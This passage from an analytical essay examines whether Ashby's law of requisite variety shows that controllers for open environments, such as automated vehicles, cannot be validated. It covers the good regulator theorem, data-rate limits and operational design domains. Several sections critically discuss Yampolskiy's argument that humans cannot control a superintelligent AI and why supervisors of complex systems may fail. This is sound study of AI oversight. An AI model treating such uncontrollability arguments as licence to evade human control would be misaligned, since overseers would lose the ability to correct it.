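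They write about control, not testing, but their conclusion also affects the dilemma. If no controller is ever fully adequate, there are no "adequate but untestable" controllers for an open environment. Full validation is then impossible because it would have to establish that a controller is fully adequate, which would be false.

### Behaviour too varied to examine

Even a controller with very few responses can have too many behaviours to test one by one, as in the heated bath example once the controller had a memory. Conditions that can occur together also multiply the cases to test. On a road, forty conditions that may each be present or absent, such as rain, glare or a cyclist on the left, make 2⁴⁰ combinations. A simulator that ran a thousand combinations a second would take about 35 years to run them all.

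The law supports this premise less than one might expect, because it sets a minimum for the number of responses, not for the work of checking them. The bath controller has all the variety it needs, and examiners can check it completely in four trials. Checking becomes impractical when a controller has memory, learns, or faces many conditions that matter in combination. The premise also assumes that examiners must check cases one by one, but they usually test a sample.

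Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to deriving the dilemma from the law. His article collects impossibility results from many fields, and he quotes Ashby at length in the section on control theory. He argues that a superintelligence would face an almost infinite range of possibilities in the real world. To have the requisite variety for safety, it would need a general ability to create new knowledge. Limiting what it might come up with would also take away variety that it needs, so nobody could control it.

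The last step is doubtful. The law requires enough responses, not every possible one. If the bath's heater had a fifth setting that boiled the water, an engineer could remove it and the controller would lose nothing it needed. Yampolskiy's inference holds only if nobody can separate the dangerous responses from the necessary ones. That may be true in an open environment, where a response that looks useless today may be the right one for a disturbance nobody has thought of, but it is a further assumption.

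Chin and colleagues describe a similar conflict more cautiously. Making a subordinate system conform to someone else's goals typically reduces the variety it can use. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion may gain flexibility, but it also gives them more ways to act against its interests. Chin and colleagues present this as a trade-off that organisations manage all the time, and allow that better alignment sometimes requires more variety.

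Yampolskiy chose the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence, because a solution for it would also cover easier cases. But an impossibility result for the hardest case does not extend to easier ones, so engineers might still be able to validate a lane-keeping system even if nobody could control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to future work.

When Yampolskiy turns to testing, he no longer uses Ashby's law. He quotes a software engineer's view that comprehensive testing of software is impossible and that any estimate of reliability will be very vague. He also relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He accepts the usual reply that designers do not have to deal with every possible program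 and can build one with the properties they want.

He thinks they probably won't. A leading machine-learning conference may attract more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so he estimates that about 1 per cent of researchers are safety-minded. Assuming they are ten times as productive as the rest, he gives them at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary" one. Attendance figures are a weak basis for such an estimate. More importantly, a program that somebody wrote without thinking about safety is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not rule out proving things about particular programs.

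Chin and colleagues draw a distinction more useful to a tester, between a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) and its effective variety (what it will do in operation). They argue that the law applies to effective variety. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if someone has configured it never to run at full power, the room will still get cold. In these terms, the larger bath with the poor sensor has an intrinsic variety of 2 bits and an effective variety of 1 bit.

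An inspector can find the heater's intrinsic variety in its specification. Effective variety depends on the rule that connects what the controller senses to what it does. Nobody has written that rule down for a learned controller, so the inspector has to watch the controller at work, which brings back the problem of numbers. Counting the responses the controller uses is not enough either, as the reversed bath controller showed.

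### Why a supervisor may face the same problem

Ashby himself saw the law as a limit on the people who study a system, as well as on its controller. Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Ashby discusses "the investigator's limitation" and compares the law with the conservation of energy. Engineers and physicists found conservation of energy very valuable, although it seemed at first only to rule out things such as perpetual motion. Ashby hoped that requisite variety would likewise lead scientists to develop new strategies for complex systems, instead of copying those of physics and chemistry.

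Ashby also applied the law to human intelligence. In an intelligence test, people select right answers from wrong ones, which is the same operation as choosing a response to a disturbance. A person's intelligence therefore cannot exceed their capacity to take in and pass on information. Ashby was writing about research, not the approval of machines, but people who test or supervise a controller also have limited capacity.

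The larger bath shows how the problem can recur if the user will accept only the original temperature. With the poor sensor, the best rule leaves six possible temperatures, so a supervisor that adjusts the water afterwards needs six responses, counting "do nothing" as one. A single controller doing the whole job would need twelve.

Now suppose nobody has validated the first controller and it might choose any setting at any time. The water could then end up at any of 21 temperatures, from 11 degrees too cold to 9 degrees too warm, so the supervisor needs 21 responses. Correcting an unpredictable controller therefore takes more variety than replacing it. A supervisor that disconnected the heater in advance and controlled the temperature itself would still need twelve responses.

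This is the best support the law gives any of the three premises, but it depends on the supervisor having to restore one particular outcome. If any of several safe outcomes will do, a single fallback, such as stopping the car, may be enough for many different disturbances.

Chin and colleagues describe a human supervisor with too little variety, who has to oversee an assembly process too complex for them, cannot decide what to do, and so does nothing. Everyone may believe that there is human oversight, but it fails predictably. However, Chin and colleagues do not think that an overseer always has to match everything it oversees. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can control a flock without controlling each sheep at every moment.

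Burton and colleagues analyse a fatal crash in which a human backup failed. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's automated-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the classification changed.

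The software identified an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had suppressed braking in that situation because the alarm might be false, and they relied on the safety driver to take over, but she was looking at her phone. The vehicle's factory emergency braking system was off to keep it from interfering with the software under test.

The crash shows that adding a supervisor does not by itself make a system safe, but it is weak evidence for the third premise. The safety driver needed only to watch the road and brake, not to choose among a large number of responses. In Ashby's terms, the failure was in her input channel.

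### The good regulator theorem

Examiners might avoid having to check too many behaviours if they could examine whatever produces the controller's behaviour instead. If the controller uses an internal model of its environment, they could compare that model with the world. Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, now usually called the good regulator theorem, seems to guarantee that every successful controller has such a model.

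Conant and Ashby consider a system in which events occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each event, possibly at random, and the event and response together determine the outcome, as in Ashby's table. Conant and Ashby mention that one can define good regulation as keeping outcomes within a set of good ones, but in their proof they call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. The proof has four steps.

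1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response to an event and sometimes another, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes.
2. Make the response that leads to the less likely outcome slightly rarer and the other slightly more common. (If the outcomes are equally likely, either response will do.) The probabilities of the two outcomes are now further apart, and this lowers the entropy.
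3. The entropy was already as low as possible, so the supposition must be false. All the responses that an optimal regulator makes to the same event lead to the same outcome.
4. It therefore does not matter which of these responses the regulator makes. Keeping one for each event and dropping the others gives the simplest optimal regulator.

The result is a mapping, a rule that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model. For the original bath, it is the four-line rule that matches each disturbance with a heater setting. A controller that tossed a coin to choose between two identical heating elements would control the bath's temperature just as well without following such a mapping. Conant and Ashby accept that regulators like this exist and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

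This is one reason critics say the paper proves less than its title claims. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that the proof covers only some good regulators. They also point out that researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, have produced many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent internal model.

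Another objection is that the good regulator theorem uses the word "model" too loosely. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who called the claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem's definition is so permissive that it fits systems that use no internal model. In his view, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use.

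The bath controller illustrates the objection. It can follow its four-line rule without any record of how much a jug of water cools the bath, so nobody could use the rule to predict a temperature. If one response is best for every event, the mapping assigns that response to all of them and still counts as a model under the theorem, although it contains no information about how the events differ.

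Using entropy causes a further problem for validation, because a regulator can be optimal by Conant and Ashby's definition while it holds the wrong outcome steady. A player in Ashby's game who forced the losing outcome *b* every time would be an optimal regulator.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that avoids some of these difficulties. They start with a set of good states for the combined system of controller and environment. A controller counts as a good regulator if this set contains a group of states that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the controller as a belief about which states the environment may be in, and these beliefs change consistently as the controller receives sensor readings.

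This theorem applies to every good regulator in their sense, but it requires a different idea of what a model is. The beliefs are the observer's interpretation, and another observer might interpret the same controller differently. The beliefs may also be trivial, since a controller with only one internal state has a single, unchanging belief about which states the environment may be in. The theorem also starts from a given description of the environment, so if that description omits hot flasks, the beliefs will not cover them.

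The argument from the 1970 theorem assumes that a successful controller must have a model of its environment. If so, an error in the model will lead to an error in control, and engineers must validate the model to validate the controller. They cannot finish doing so in an open environment, because they have no complete description of the world to compare the model with. Conant and Ashby add that if the statistics of the environment change slowly, the best regulator needs a model that changes with them, so the result of any check could go out of date.

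Writers on AI have used parts of this argument. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem when they say that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment. In one of their examples, a bus company cuts routes that users of its timetable app rarely take, although elderly passengers may hardly appear in the app's data. The decision makes sense given the data, but the company has a false picture of who uses its buses. Burton and McDermid list a mismatch between a system's model of its environment and the actual environment as a source of technical uncertainty, a point that does not depend on the theorem.

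Yampolskiy applies the theorem to human controllers, arguing that people cannot model a superintelligent system and so cannot control it. He quotes both the exact version, which includes the condition about simplicity, and the looser claim that every effective regulator must be a model. His argument uses "model" in the ordinary sense of understanding how something works, whereas the theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping.

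Engineers have good reason to check a controller's model if it has one that they can inspect. The theorem does not show that every controller has one, or that checking it would be enough. A controller can predict correctly and still do the wrong thing. In Tempe, the vehicle's software was wrong about what was in front of it for much of the approach, but in the last 1.2 seconds it correctly predicted a collision and still did not brake.

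## The case that the law proves less than is claimed

Ashby compared his law with the conservation of energy, which an experiment could in principle have refuted. No experiment could refute Ashby's law, and some critics object that people forget this difference. Others object to how people count disturbances, to treating variety as complexity, and to counting a weak action the same as a strong one.

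### A theorem, not a discovery about the world

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's idea "a limited tautology" and denies that it is a generally applicable law. In his view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss other ways to design an effective controller. He accepts it as one strategy among others, useful for certain control problems.

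He is right on the logical point, and Ashby would have agreed. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, a history of systems thinking, also calls the law a mathematical theorem and not a physical law. The claim that some phenomena contradict the law is weaker, because a theorem has no counterexamples, only cases that fall outside its conditions. A tortoise's shell contradicts the slogan that only variety can destroy variety, since it protects the animal without selecting a response, but it does not contradict the inequality that includes k, the measure of what a system absorbs without active regulation.

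Dewhurst's practical warning is better founded, because people do give the kind of advice that worries him. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn reason that a system may face unlimited variety, so designers should always try to maximize its internal variety. An owner of the heated bath who took this advice would keep adding heater settings. Fitting a lid to keep out draughts, or asking whether the user could live with 35°C, might do more good for less money without adding any responses.

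Extra responses also add wrong choices. A fifth heater setting that added 8 degrees would raise the number of possible rules for the original bath from 256 to 625, and still only one would work. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, recommends the opposite, a "lean controller" that holds no more information than it needs. He imagines a government that records every citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, which makes four states. If the government acts only when someone becomes a rich communist, it needs to record only two states.

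The best reply to Dewhurst is that a tautology can still rule out designs. Suppose an inventor offers a program that makes every computer file shorter and can always restore the original. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and the program could not restore both. We can reject the program without running it. Ashby's law lets an engineer reject a four-setting heater for the twelve-disturbance bath in the same way, if the user insists on a single temperature. This can save the cost of building and testing a design that cannot work. But the law cannot show that a controller will work, because one that passes the count may still be wired in reverse.

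Researchers have nevertheless looked for the law in data. De Raadt (1988), in *Models, information, and systems viability*, derived hypotheses from a quantitative relationship among uncertainty, complexity, information and success, and tested them on data from insurance agents. Such a study cannot provide evidence for or against the theorem, but it can show whether a particular kind of work resembles Ashby's table closely enough for the theorem to be useful.

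In *Requisite Variety and Firm Performance*, Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that earlier empirical tests measured variety but not how much of it was required. Their own study examined how well 174 software firms that had gone public noticed risks, innovated and performed. The same criticism applies to machines, because the number of manoeuvres in a vehicle's software means little until somebody has worked out how many it needs on the road.

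### One street, counted more than once

The variety a controller needs on the road depends on the number of disturbances, and that number depends on which ones an engineer treats as the same. Ryan counts two disturbances as one if the same response can deal with both. He adds in a footnote that this way of counting "does a lot of the work" in the law, and that real applications are valid only if they satisfy it.

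Suppose a small driverless shuttle has two responses, "continue" and "stop", and its engineers list six situations on its route. An outcome is acceptable if the shuttle avoids both collisions and unnecessary stops.

| Situation | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | acceptable | needless stop |
| Plastic bag blowing past | acceptable | needless stop |
| Pedestrian | collision | acceptable |
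| Cyclist | collision | acceptable |
| Fallen branch | collision | acceptable |
| Parked van | collision | acceptable |

Two engineers assess the same shuttle on the same street. The first counts six disturbances and two responses, divides, and concludes that there must be at least three different outcomes. Only one kind of outcome is acceptable, so she rejects the shuttle. Her colleague, counting as Ryan does, finds two disturbances, "something solid ahead" and "nothing solid ahead", and concludes that two responses are enough.

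The first engineer has made an easy mistake. Dividing six by two gives the minimum number of outcomes only if no outcome repeats within a column, but "acceptable" appears four times under "Stop". With k = 4, the minimum is 6/(2 × 4), which rounds up to one outcome, so the law gives no reason to reject the shuttle.

The second engineer's arithmetic was correct, but he may be wrong too, because his table left out a case. On one stretch of the route, a bus often follows so closely that it will hit the shuttle if the shuttle brakes hard. When a pedestrian steps out there, the shuttle has to steer round them. That makes three disturbances by Ryan's count, and the shuttle has only two responses.

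Berrisford makes a similar point about two people managing a lake. One watches the water level and the flow in and out to keep the level within limits. The other watches the numbers of several species to keep them in balance. A sluice gate with a few positions could have ample variety for the first job and far too little for the second.

Ryan's rule also needs tidying up, because a disturbance may have more than one remedy. A vehicle might deal with a pothole by slowing or steering, with a fallen branch by steering or stopping, and with a traffic light about to turn green by stopping or slowing. Any two of these have a remedy in common, so the rule would merge all three into one disturbance. Yet no single response deals with all of them, and the vehicle needs two. (Ryan also prints the law's inequality the wrong way round, as an upper limit on the variety of outcomes. That would guarantee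 a steady temperature to any bath controller with four responses, including the one wired in reverse.)

A defender of the law can answer the charge that the count is arbitrary by pointing out that it depends on the table, whatever names people give to the rows. Once engineers have marked the acceptable outcomes, they can look for the smallest set of responses that includes at least one acceptable response for every row. For the six-row table, that set has two responses. Splitting "pedestrian" into pedestrians with and without umbrellas makes the table longer, but two responses are still enough.

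This is a good answer, but to find the smallest set, the engineers must already know which responses work in which situations. That is much of what a test programme is supposed to find out, so the count cannot serve as independent evidence that the controller is adequate.

### A simple rule with endless responses

Many writers restate the law in terms of complexity. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) begins with an example consistent with Ashby's law, in which a robot that installs four types of screw must distinguish four situations and act accordingly. If two types are added, it must handle six. The paper then follows the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam in treating variety as a synonym for complexity, and arrives at a "law of requisite complexity", under which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. Anyone who accepts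 this law and also believes that complex controllers are untestable will conclude that controllers for complex environments are untestable.

Gershenson cannot treat "variety" and "complexity" as synonyms under his own definitions. He measures complexity as the product of two quantities, one highest when a system is completely unpredictable and the other highest when it is completely regular. Complexity is therefore lowest at both extremes. If the larger bath's twelve amounts of cooling are equally likely and unrelated, they are completely unpredictable, so their complexity is at its lowest and a law of requisite complexity would require almost no complexity in the controller. Ashby's law, however, requires a heater with twelve settings if the user accepts only one temperature.

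Gershenson does have some evidence, from work on traffic lights that coordinate themselves through local interactions. The lights came close to a theoretical optimum at every density of traffic, and fell furthest short at the densities where they were less complex than the traffic. But his measure of complexity concerns how varied and how regular the lights' behaviour is, so it does not show that the rule behind that behaviour has to be complicated.

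A short example from control theory shows how far apart the two can be. Let x be the error, the distance of some quantity from its target. At each step the system multiplies the error by a, the controller adds a response u, and a disturbance w adds something of its own:

x′ = ax + u + w,

where x′ is the error at the next step. Suppose a = 4, so an error left alone quadruples each time, and suppose w always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The controller follows the rule u = −ax, which here is u = −4x. Then

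x′ = 4x − 4x + w = w,

and from the next step on, the error is never more than 0.5, however large it was to begin with.

The controller has a different response to each of infinitely many possible errors, so its variety is unlimited, but its design and the check each fit on one line. The algebra covers every value of x at once, whereas testing the values one at a time would never finish. A controller can therefore have unlimited variety and still be easy to check completely.

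The check depends on the value of a. If a is actually 4.5, the rule leaves x′ = 0.5x + w and the error settles within 1 of the target, which may be good enough. If a is 5.2, the rule leaves x′ = 1.2x + w and errors grow without limit. The rule works for any fixed value of a between 3 and 5. The rest of the validation is to confirm that a stays in that range, that w is no bigger than assumed, and that the machinery can deliver the response. This is not trivial, but it is far less work than examining every error separately.

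Linear systems with many variables also allow general checks. Casti (1985), in *Canonical Models and the Law of Requisite Variety*, related Ashby's law to two of their standard properties, reachability and observability. A system is reachable if its inputs can bring it into any state, and observable if its state can be worked out from measurements of its outputs. In the foreword, Boris Segerståhl goes further and describes the law as equivalent to the fundamental theorem of linear realization theory, which deals with building a model that reproduces a system's inputs and outputs. Engineers can check both properties with matrix calculations, even though the system has infinitely many states. A learned controller with millions of adjustable parameters seldom allows such simple checks. The difficulty comes from how the controller represents its rule and has little to do with how many responses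 it has.

### The limit on information

The one-line rule needs the exact value of x at every step, and no real sensor supplies that. This gives defenders of the law their best reply, which is that a controller, however simple its design, must receive information about the error at some minimum rate.

Suppose the sensor can send the controller one of M different messages at each step. Both can use the messages so far to compute a range of width L that contains x. They can then work as follows.

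1. The sensor divides the range into M equal parts and reports which part contains x. The uncertainty falls to L/M.
2. The controller sets u to −4 times the midpoint of that part.
3. The system multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 4, and the disturbance adds 1, the width of its own range. The new range has a width of 4L/M + 1 and is centred on the target.

With five messages, a range of width 5 becomes 4 × 5/5 + 1 = 5 wide at the next step, so the error stays within 2.5 indefinitely. With four messages, a range of width L becomes L + 1 wide, so it grows at every step.

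| Messages per step | Bits per step | Largest error, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 0.5005 |
| Exact measurement | unlimited | 0.5 |

A better code would not make the four-message sensor adequate, because at least one of the four messages must cover a quarter or more of the range. Multiplying by 4 makes that part at least as wide as the original range, and the disturbance then widens it further. This is the same argument as the counting proof of Ashby's law, with widths in place of numbers of rows.

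Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. If |a| is greater than 1, keeping the error bounded takes more than log₂|a| bits per step on average. For a = 4, that means more than 2 bits. If |a| is less than 1, errors shrink by themselves and the controller needs no information to keep them bounded. A system like that absorbs disturbances, as the stirred bath did.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound that does not depend on the system being linear, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999). They compared a controller that measures the system with one that has to fix its action in advance. If X is the state of the system, C is the controller's action and I(X;C) is the information that the action carries about the state, then

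entropy removed with measurement ≤ most entropy removable without it + I(X;C).

The middle term is the largest reduction that any fixed action could achieve, whatever the probabilities of the starting states. Each bit of measurement therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit more than it could have removed without measuring.

If all twelve disturbances to the stirred bath are equally likely, the stirrer removes 1.58 of the 3.58 bits of uncertainty without any measurement, and a sensor that identifies the flask supplies the 2 bits of information needed to remove the rest. A sensor that could report only whether the flask was one of the two colder ones would supply 1 bit, leaving at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the final temperature.

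These results do restore a limit that no design can avoid. But the limit applies to the flow of information, and it does not require a controller to be as complex as the system it controls. The five-message controller, for example, needs only a five-line table. The minimum rate is also low in many practical cases. A system with a = 4 that runs at a hundred steps a second needs a little over 200 bits a second, while an ordinary video camera produces millions. Extracting the relevant bits from the camera's output is much harder than supplying enough bits, as the Tempe crash showed.

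### Small actions and large disturbances

Counting responses also leaves out how strong they are. Suppose the owner of the original bath replaces its heater with ten small elements, each adding 0.6°C in ten minutes when on. They allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on-off patterns. Somebody then tips in enough ice to cool the water by 10°C. If ice and no ice are the only disturbances, the controller has 512 times as many responses as disturbances. But all ten elements together add only 6°C, so the water ends at 32.5°C.

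Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, propose a version of the law that takes this into account. They argue that a controller facing disturbances of very different sizes needs to match them in scale as well as variety. Scale here means roughly how many parts of the controller act together. Many muscle fibres pulling together can easily move a limb that one fibre would hardly move, but they can't do anything else at the same time.

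The ten heating elements illustrate the trade-off. If each element switches independently, there are 10 bits of variety, all of it in the behaviour of single elements. If the owner wires them into two groups of five, only 2 bits remain, but each group produces five times the heat of one element. With a single switch for all ten, there is 1 bit, which controls the full heat output.

| Wiring | Patterns | Variety in actions of 1 or more elements | Variety in actions of 5 or more | Variety in actions of all 10 |
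|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent elements | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| One switch for all ten | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Norman and Bar-Yam call a graph of variety against scale a complexity profile. For each wiring in the table, the variety at all scales from one element to ten adds up to 10 bits (10 × 1, 2 × 5 and 1 × 10), so more variety in large actions means less in small ones. The multiscale law requires enough variety at each scale on which disturbances occur, and a surplus at one scale does not make up for a shortage at another.

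The first row contains zeros because ten independent elements are all on at once only by chance. If each is on half the time regardless of the others, all ten are on in about one interval in a thousand, which is too rare to rely on when the jug of cold water needs all 6 degrees. The profile describes how the parts behave in use. A central controller with ten separate switches could turn on two elements for a slight draught and all ten for the jug, but then the elements would no longer be independent, and the controller would need information about what had gone into the water.

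Norman and Bar-Yam think that central control suits large responses but handles small local ones badly, because locally important details are lost as information moves up the hierarchy. In the body, the nerves and muscles can catch a baseball but cannot eliminate a bacterium, and the reverse is true of the immune system. They use this comparison to argue that armies need small, locally independent units as well as conventional forces. The comparison explains the idea well, but it is an analogy, not a measurement of bodies or armies.

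The bucket of ice does not contradict Ashby's original law, because the law does not imply that having enough responses is sufficient for control. His table records the temperature in every cell, so an engineer who fills in the row for ice will see that it contains nothing between 36°C and 37°C. The multiscale version is most useful to people who skip the table and only count responses. A test report can make the same omission. A record of ten thousand different small steering corrections, all made without error, contains a great deal of variety but is very little evidence of how the vehicle would handle an emergency stop on a wet road.

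### What is left for the tester

The argument from Ashby's law that nobody can validate a controller for an open environment has two steps. The first is that a varied environment requires a varied controller, and the second is that testing a varied controller is unmanageable. The objections leave a weaker version of the first step intact. If the environment requires many different responses, the controller must have them, they must be strong enough, and it must receive enough information to choose among them.

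The law does not support the second part. The controller of the larger bath could follow any of 16,777,216 rules, but if it has no memory and always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, twelve trials are enough to check the rule it follows. Memory would multiply the number of trials needed, whether the controller had two responses or two hundred.

Testing a system also differs from regulating it. Ashby's law limits whatever has to hold an outcome steady, which a tester does not have to do. She only has to cause the disturbances, or wait for them, and check whether the result is acceptable. For the bath, she could use a lamp that lights when the temperature at the end of an interval is outside 36–37°C. The lamp needs only two states, whether there are four disturbances or four thousand. Similarly, the buyer in Ashby's example could compare two water-baths without being able to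 control either. The lamp is enough to establish that a controller failed, though finding out why would take far more information.

Testing becomes part of regulation when somebody acts on the results. An inspector who approves or rejects controllers regulates what goes into use, and the designs submitted to her are the disturbances. Of the 256 possible rules for the original bath, 255 are bad, but she needs only two responses because rejection keeps all 255 out of use. She also needs one reliable bit of information about each design. Four trials provide it for the bath, but for a vehicle on a public road she would first have to know which trials to run.

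## The case for narrowing the task and adding a simple supervisor

Engineers who accept that nobody can validate a controller for every road usually do two things. They restrict the conditions in which the controller works, so that it meets fewer disturbances and an inspector has fewer trials to run. They also add a supervisor that can bring the vehicle to a safe state when the controller gets into difficulty. In terms of Ashby's law, the restriction removes rows from the table, and the supervisor relies on a response that produces the same acceptable outcome in many of the remaining rows.

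### What a constraint saves

When a controller has too little variety for a large environment, Ashby says the user can lower the standard, which Ashby considers a somewhat trivial solution, or the designer can enlarge the controller. If neither is possible, the only hope is that the disturbances vary less than they first seemed to. He calls this reduction in variety a constraint.

One of Ashby's examples is the British traffic signal, which has three lamps, each lit or unlit, so eight combinations are conceivable. Only four occur in the normal sequence: red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. A controller obeying the signal therefore needs to distinguish only four cases, which takes 2 bits instead of 3.

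A constraint can save far more over a sequence of events. Adams and colleagues work through one of Ashby's exercises, about lists of ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 4. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such lists. If neighbouring numbers may differ by no more than 1, only 21,892 remain, and the variety falls from 20 bits to 14.4. The same constraint on the heated bath's sequences of ten disturbances would cut the time to run them all from about two hundred years to a little over four.

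Some constraints are more reliable than others. The planets follow Newton's laws without supervision, but a traffic signal keeps to its four combinations of lamps only while it has power and its wiring is sound. A signal with all three lamps dark is a fifth combination, and a controller built for four may have no response to it.

### Stating where the vehicle may go

An operational design domain is a constraint that engineers impose by deciding where and when the system may run. The invented figures below illustrate how much a restriction can remove.

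| Factor | Kinds found on all roads | Kinds allowed in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | 8 | 1 |
| Weather | 8 | 2 |
| Lighting | 4 | 1 |
| Mix of other road users | 16 | 4 |
| Combinations | 4,096 | 8 |
| Variety | 12 bits | 3 bits |

If every combination needed its own response, the controller would need 8 responses in the domain and 4,096 outside it. In real domains, the limits also depend on one another. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners, mentions a trial in which a vehicle might be allowed 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain.

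Developers also have to choose how finely to describe the domain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York, sets out a procedure for doing this. It helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guidance covers robots, ships and satellites as well as cars, so it uses the broader term "operational domain model" for what the car industry calls the operational design domain.

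Developers begin the procedure by defining what the system will do by itself. A robot that delivers parcels in an office might travel without help but rely on a person to load it. The developers then describe the domain, check that its scope and level of detail are right, and list the scenarios that can arise in it. An office model that contains only "walls" and "doors" is too coarse, because a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a door made of translucent material. A model for a shuttle in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations grows until nobody can analyse them.

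As in the semaphore problem, the variety depends on how finely someone looks. The right level of detail depends on which differences affect the outcome for the machine being built, and its developers may learn that only late in the work. Hawkins and colleagues therefore have developers revisit the description as they learn more, and compare their scenarios with records from systems already in operation. Hawkins and colleagues do not expect the list of scenarios ever to be complete, and they write that an exhaustive and detailed list for an urban street is impossible because there are too many scenarios. Narrowing the domain reduces the number of unlisted scenarios but does not eliminate them.

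### The stated domain and the one the vehicle meets

The table helps only if the vehicle stays within the conditions it lists. HORIBA MIRA distinguishes three domains that people often conflate. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intended the vehicle to operate. The target operating domain is the place where an operator will run it, down to the named streets. The current operating domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment, and it may lie outside the other two.

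Hawkins and colleagues use an example like the following to show why a system has to recognise the edge of its own domain. A car is designed for motorways, but an accident closes the lanes and the police direct traffic onto a minor road. The car now has to deal with oncoming traffic and perhaps cyclists, although the designers' statement of its domain has not changed.

They state that perfect recognition is impossible. A car may have no instrument that measures the intensity of rain, so its designers might use the setting of the automatic wipers instead. That is reasonable if the wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the permitted limit. A drone whose domain allows winds below 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit, since its readings are noisy and arrive late. The margin makes the drone safer but grounds it on some days when it could have flown.

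Some domains are not continuous. A system that looks for tumours in scans might be valid for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85 but not for those in between, because of gaps in its training data. Conditions can also hover around a limit of the domain, so that the system keeps switching on and off. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the system should then be treated as outside the domain for some minimum time.

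Crossing the limits of a narrowed task is also dangerous. In one example, an autonomous ship is allowed to steer itself only where the channel is wide enough, so it repeatedly hands control to the crew and takes it back as the width varies. It may keep control after the channel has become too narrow, or give it up in open water for no good reason, when nobody on the bridge is ready to take over.

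HORIBA MIRA would deal with part of the gap by tying approval to a place. Testing a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry would not qualify it for approval in Milton Keynes. Some of the people it consulted objected that this would make the business hard to expand, and wanted to approve a vehicle once and deploy it anywhere. HORIBA MIRA accepts that as a long-term aim but considers it unrealistic for now. It would let a manufacturer do less testing in a new place after showing that the system had adapted well to similar places, but it would always require some.

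This seems right, but naming the streets fixes only the features that don't change, such as the radius of a bend. The weather, the roadworks and the people still vary, so the vehicle needs a fallback for them. The report also quotes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its vehicles in 2020. The software would not plan a route outside a mapped area, and if conditions changed suddenly, as in a snowstorm, the vehicle would stop safely until they improved.

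### Learned parts and model-based parts

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) compares the two usual kinds of controller that designers can build within the domain. Traditional engineering starts from explicit models and requirements, which engineers can check, but it cannot cope with the complexity of a busy road. A single neural network trained to turn camera images into steering commands can cope with more of that complexity, but nobody can explain its decisions well enough to trust it in a critical system.

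They recommend a hybrid in which neural networks interpret the images, since nothing else does it as well, and a model-based part decides how to act on the result. They also divide decisions by time scale. Keeping a safe distance is a short-term goal that engineers can state mathematically and meet with established control theory. Reaching the destination is a long-term goal with looser requirements. The hardest goals, such as overtaking or crossing a junction, fall between these two time scales, where safety matters and other people are unpredictable.

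The division allows what Sifakis and Harel call "relative verification", in which engineers prove that the model-based parts are correct if the learned parts are. For a shuttle, the theorem might be that if the network reports the distance to the nearest obstacle to within 2 metres, and the brakes work as specified, the shuttle stops short of the obstacle. This has the same form as the theorem about the heated bath, but one of its assumptions is about the network.

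Sifakis and Harel mention a report that a car's autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A proof that the car always slows for a yellow light would still have held, because the car slowed when its network classified the moon as one. They acknowledge that someone still has to define what a correct network is, and presume that the definition would be probabilistic.

Such a statement can make a network sound more reliable than it is. Suppose a network processes ten images a second and is within its tolerance in 99.99 per cent of them. It is then outside its tolerance in three or four of the 36,000 images it processes each hour. One bad image may do no harm, but errors tend to come in runs because successive images are very alike.

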